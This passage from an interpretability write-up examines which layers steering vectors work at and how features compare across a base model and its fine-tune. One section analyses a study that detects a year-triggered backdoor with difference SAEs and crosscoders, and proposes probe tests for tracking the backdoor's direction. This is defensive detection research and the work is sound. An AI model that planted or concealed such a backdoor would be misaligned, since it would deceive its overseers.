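A direction can also lose its effect while the information it represents is still there. *Line of Sight* (2025) found that, in a model that processes both images and text, steering vectors of equal size added at the image tokens had less effect in deeper layers. Setting all the image tokens' activations to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's answers. By then, the model had apparently moved the information it needed to other tokens, so changing the image tokens made little difference.

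In text models, the middle layers often work best. *Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025) reports the strongest effects at about layers 8 to 13, using vectors computed separately for each layer. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) tested how well a 36-layer model imitated an author's style:

| Layers steered | Style accuracy |
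|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 36.0% |
| 20 to 22 | 35.0% |
| All 36 | 2.5% |

The collapse in the last row probably comes from the total amount of steering. One style vector moved the activation by about a third of the activation's length, and adding one at every layer moves it further. The paper suggests that later layers change the effect of an early intervention, and that too few layers remain after a late intervention to turn its effect into text.

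The middle layer can also be the wrong choice. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested 24 families of concepts in five models, applying each model's last step to its intermediate layers and using the resulting word predictions to forecast where steering would work. Across layers, the forecast had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.92 with the observed effect. In a demonstration on two other models, steering at the recommended layer redirected the text towards a different entity, while steering at the middle layer had no effect in either model. If a feature from a middle-layer dictionary has no effect, a researcher should therefore try other layers before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.

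Steering at a different layer requires choosing which vector to add there. Laptev and colleagues started from layer 12 features for themes such as weddings and religion, and steered with the matching features at other layers. Sometimes another layer worked better than layer 12. For the theme of research methods, layer 5 worked best, although they had started from features at layers 12 to 25. They had not tuned the steering strengths properly, so the exact layer means little.

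*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) comes closer to following one vector through a model. The researchers trained steering vectors for reasoning at different layers. They added a vector at one layer, measured how it shifted the activations at later layers, and compared the shift with the vectors they had trained there. The cosine similarity between the two quickly fell to near zero. Yet the vectors added at most layers produced similar shifts at the last layer, with cosine similarities to one another of at least 0.75.

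Directions that look unrelated can have similar effects, so a low cosine similarity between features at two layers is weak evidence that they do different things. Direction still matters within a layer. At layers 14 and 15, the researchers trained vectors that had to be perpendicular to the original ones, and neither performed as well.

Most of these experiments use a vector computed or chosen separately for each layer, so they show where steering works but not whether one fixed direction would work at several layers.

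### Two checkpoints and four layers

Comparing a base model and its fine-tune at a single layer can also make a shared concept look specific to the fine-tuned model. Suppose both models represent false statements by the user, but the fine-tuned model does so from layer 12 and the base model only from layer 16. At layer 13, the base model would have no trace of the concept, so Latent Scaling would classify it as specific to the fine-tuned model. At layer 18, it would be shared. Fine-tuning would only have moved the concept to an earlier layer, but none of the tests at layer 13 could show this.

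Kumar did look at several layers in his study of a backdoor triggered by a year. He trained new dictionaries at layers 14, 18, 22 and 26 of a 32-layer model and took the best feature from each:

| | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference SAE, LoRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Difference SAE, all weights trained | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Crosscoder, LoRA | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
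| Crosscoder, all weights trained | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Activation difference, LoRA | 0.64% | 0.93% | 2.78% | 5.33% |
| Activation difference, all weights trained | 0.87% | 1.44% | 3.60% | 5.05% |

The first four rows give Kumar's backdoor isolation score, which cannot exceed 0.40 in this experiment. The last two give the variance of the difference between the checkpoints as a share of the activation variance. The difference SAE scores show that the method can find the backdoor at each of the four layers. They do not show that a feature from one layer would work at another, because Kumar never applied a feature across layers. They also do not show that the backdoor is equally easy to detect at all four layers, because nearly all of these scores are at the 0.40 maximum.

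Kumar suggests that the model may write the backdoor signal into the residual stream early and carry it forward, or encode it redundantly at several layers. The scores fit either explanation. He cites the change in the best feature between layers as evidence of redundancy. In the LoRA version, for example, it was number 18,472 at layer 14 and number 635 at layer 18. But these numbers are only positions in separately trained dictionaries, and Gerasimov and colleagues note that two training runs can produce the same dictionary with its features in a different order. Only a comparison of the decoder vectors would show whether the directions differ.

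The squared difference between the checkpoints' activations, relative to the activations' variance, grows about eightfold from layer 14 to layer 26 under LoRA and nearly sixfold when all weights are trained. Taking square roots, the LoRA difference rises from about 8% to 23% of the typical variation in the activations (from ratios of 0.0064 and 0.0533). The growth of activations with depth doesn't by itself explain this rise, because lengthening both models' activations equally would leave the ratio unchanged. But the ratio includes every effect of the fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure the growth of the backdoor signal alone.

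A larger difference should be easier for a crosscoder to represent, and the crosscoder's one partial success was at layer 26. But the LoRA version had a slightly larger difference at that layer and its crosscoder still failed, so size alone doesn't explain the result. The successful feature was also imprecise. 62% of its strongest activations were on samples that contained the trigger, and the rest were false positives.

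### A test that separates the four failures

To find out why a fine-tuning feature fails at another layer, a researcher would need examples labelled independently of the feature. For the Gemma feature that responds to questions about the model's own experience, these could be such questions paired with similar questions about people. The test would then compare the feature's layer, say 13, with a target layer, say 18:

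- Train a linear probe on the target layer's activations and test it on new examples. It should have access to several tokens, because attention may have moved the information to a later one.
- Measure the same activations along the feature's old direction, first with the old threshold and then with the best new one.
- Compare the old direction with the difference between the target layer's average activations on examples with and without the concept.
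- Steer at the target layer with the old direction, the new average difference and random directions, all scaled to the same fraction of the typical activation length.

The four failures should give different results:

| Failure | New probe | Old direction, old threshold | Old direction, new threshold | Steering with the old direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | Fails | Fails | Fails | May still work |
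| Direction changed | Works | Often fails | Works less well than the probe | Weaker than with the new direction |
| Threshold changed | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
| Effect lost | Works | Works | Works | Little or no effect |

The comparison with the probe matters because a new threshold can partly compensate for a rotation. In the 60-degree example, suppose random variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The new direction separates examples with and without the concept by 2, or four standard deviations, so a threshold halfway between them misclassifies about 2%. The old direction separates them by only 1, so even the best threshold misclassifies about 16%. A researcher who tried only a new threshold might accept the 16% error rate without noticing that the direction had changed.

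More than one failure can occur at once. A failed probe shows only that the concept is not linearly readable from the tokens the probe was given. The researcher should also run every step on both checkpoints. If a probe finds the concept in the base model at layer 18, the concept is not new to the model, even if the feature was exclusive to the fine-tuned model at layer 13.

Kumar's backdoor would be a convenient first case, because every sample is already labeled for the trigger. One could project the differences between the checkpoints at layer 26 onto the decoder vector of the best feature at layer 14. If this separated the trigger samples as well as a vector fitted at layer 26, the model would probably be carrying the same signal forward. If only the vector fitted at layer 26 worked, the backdoor's direction would have changed between the two layers.
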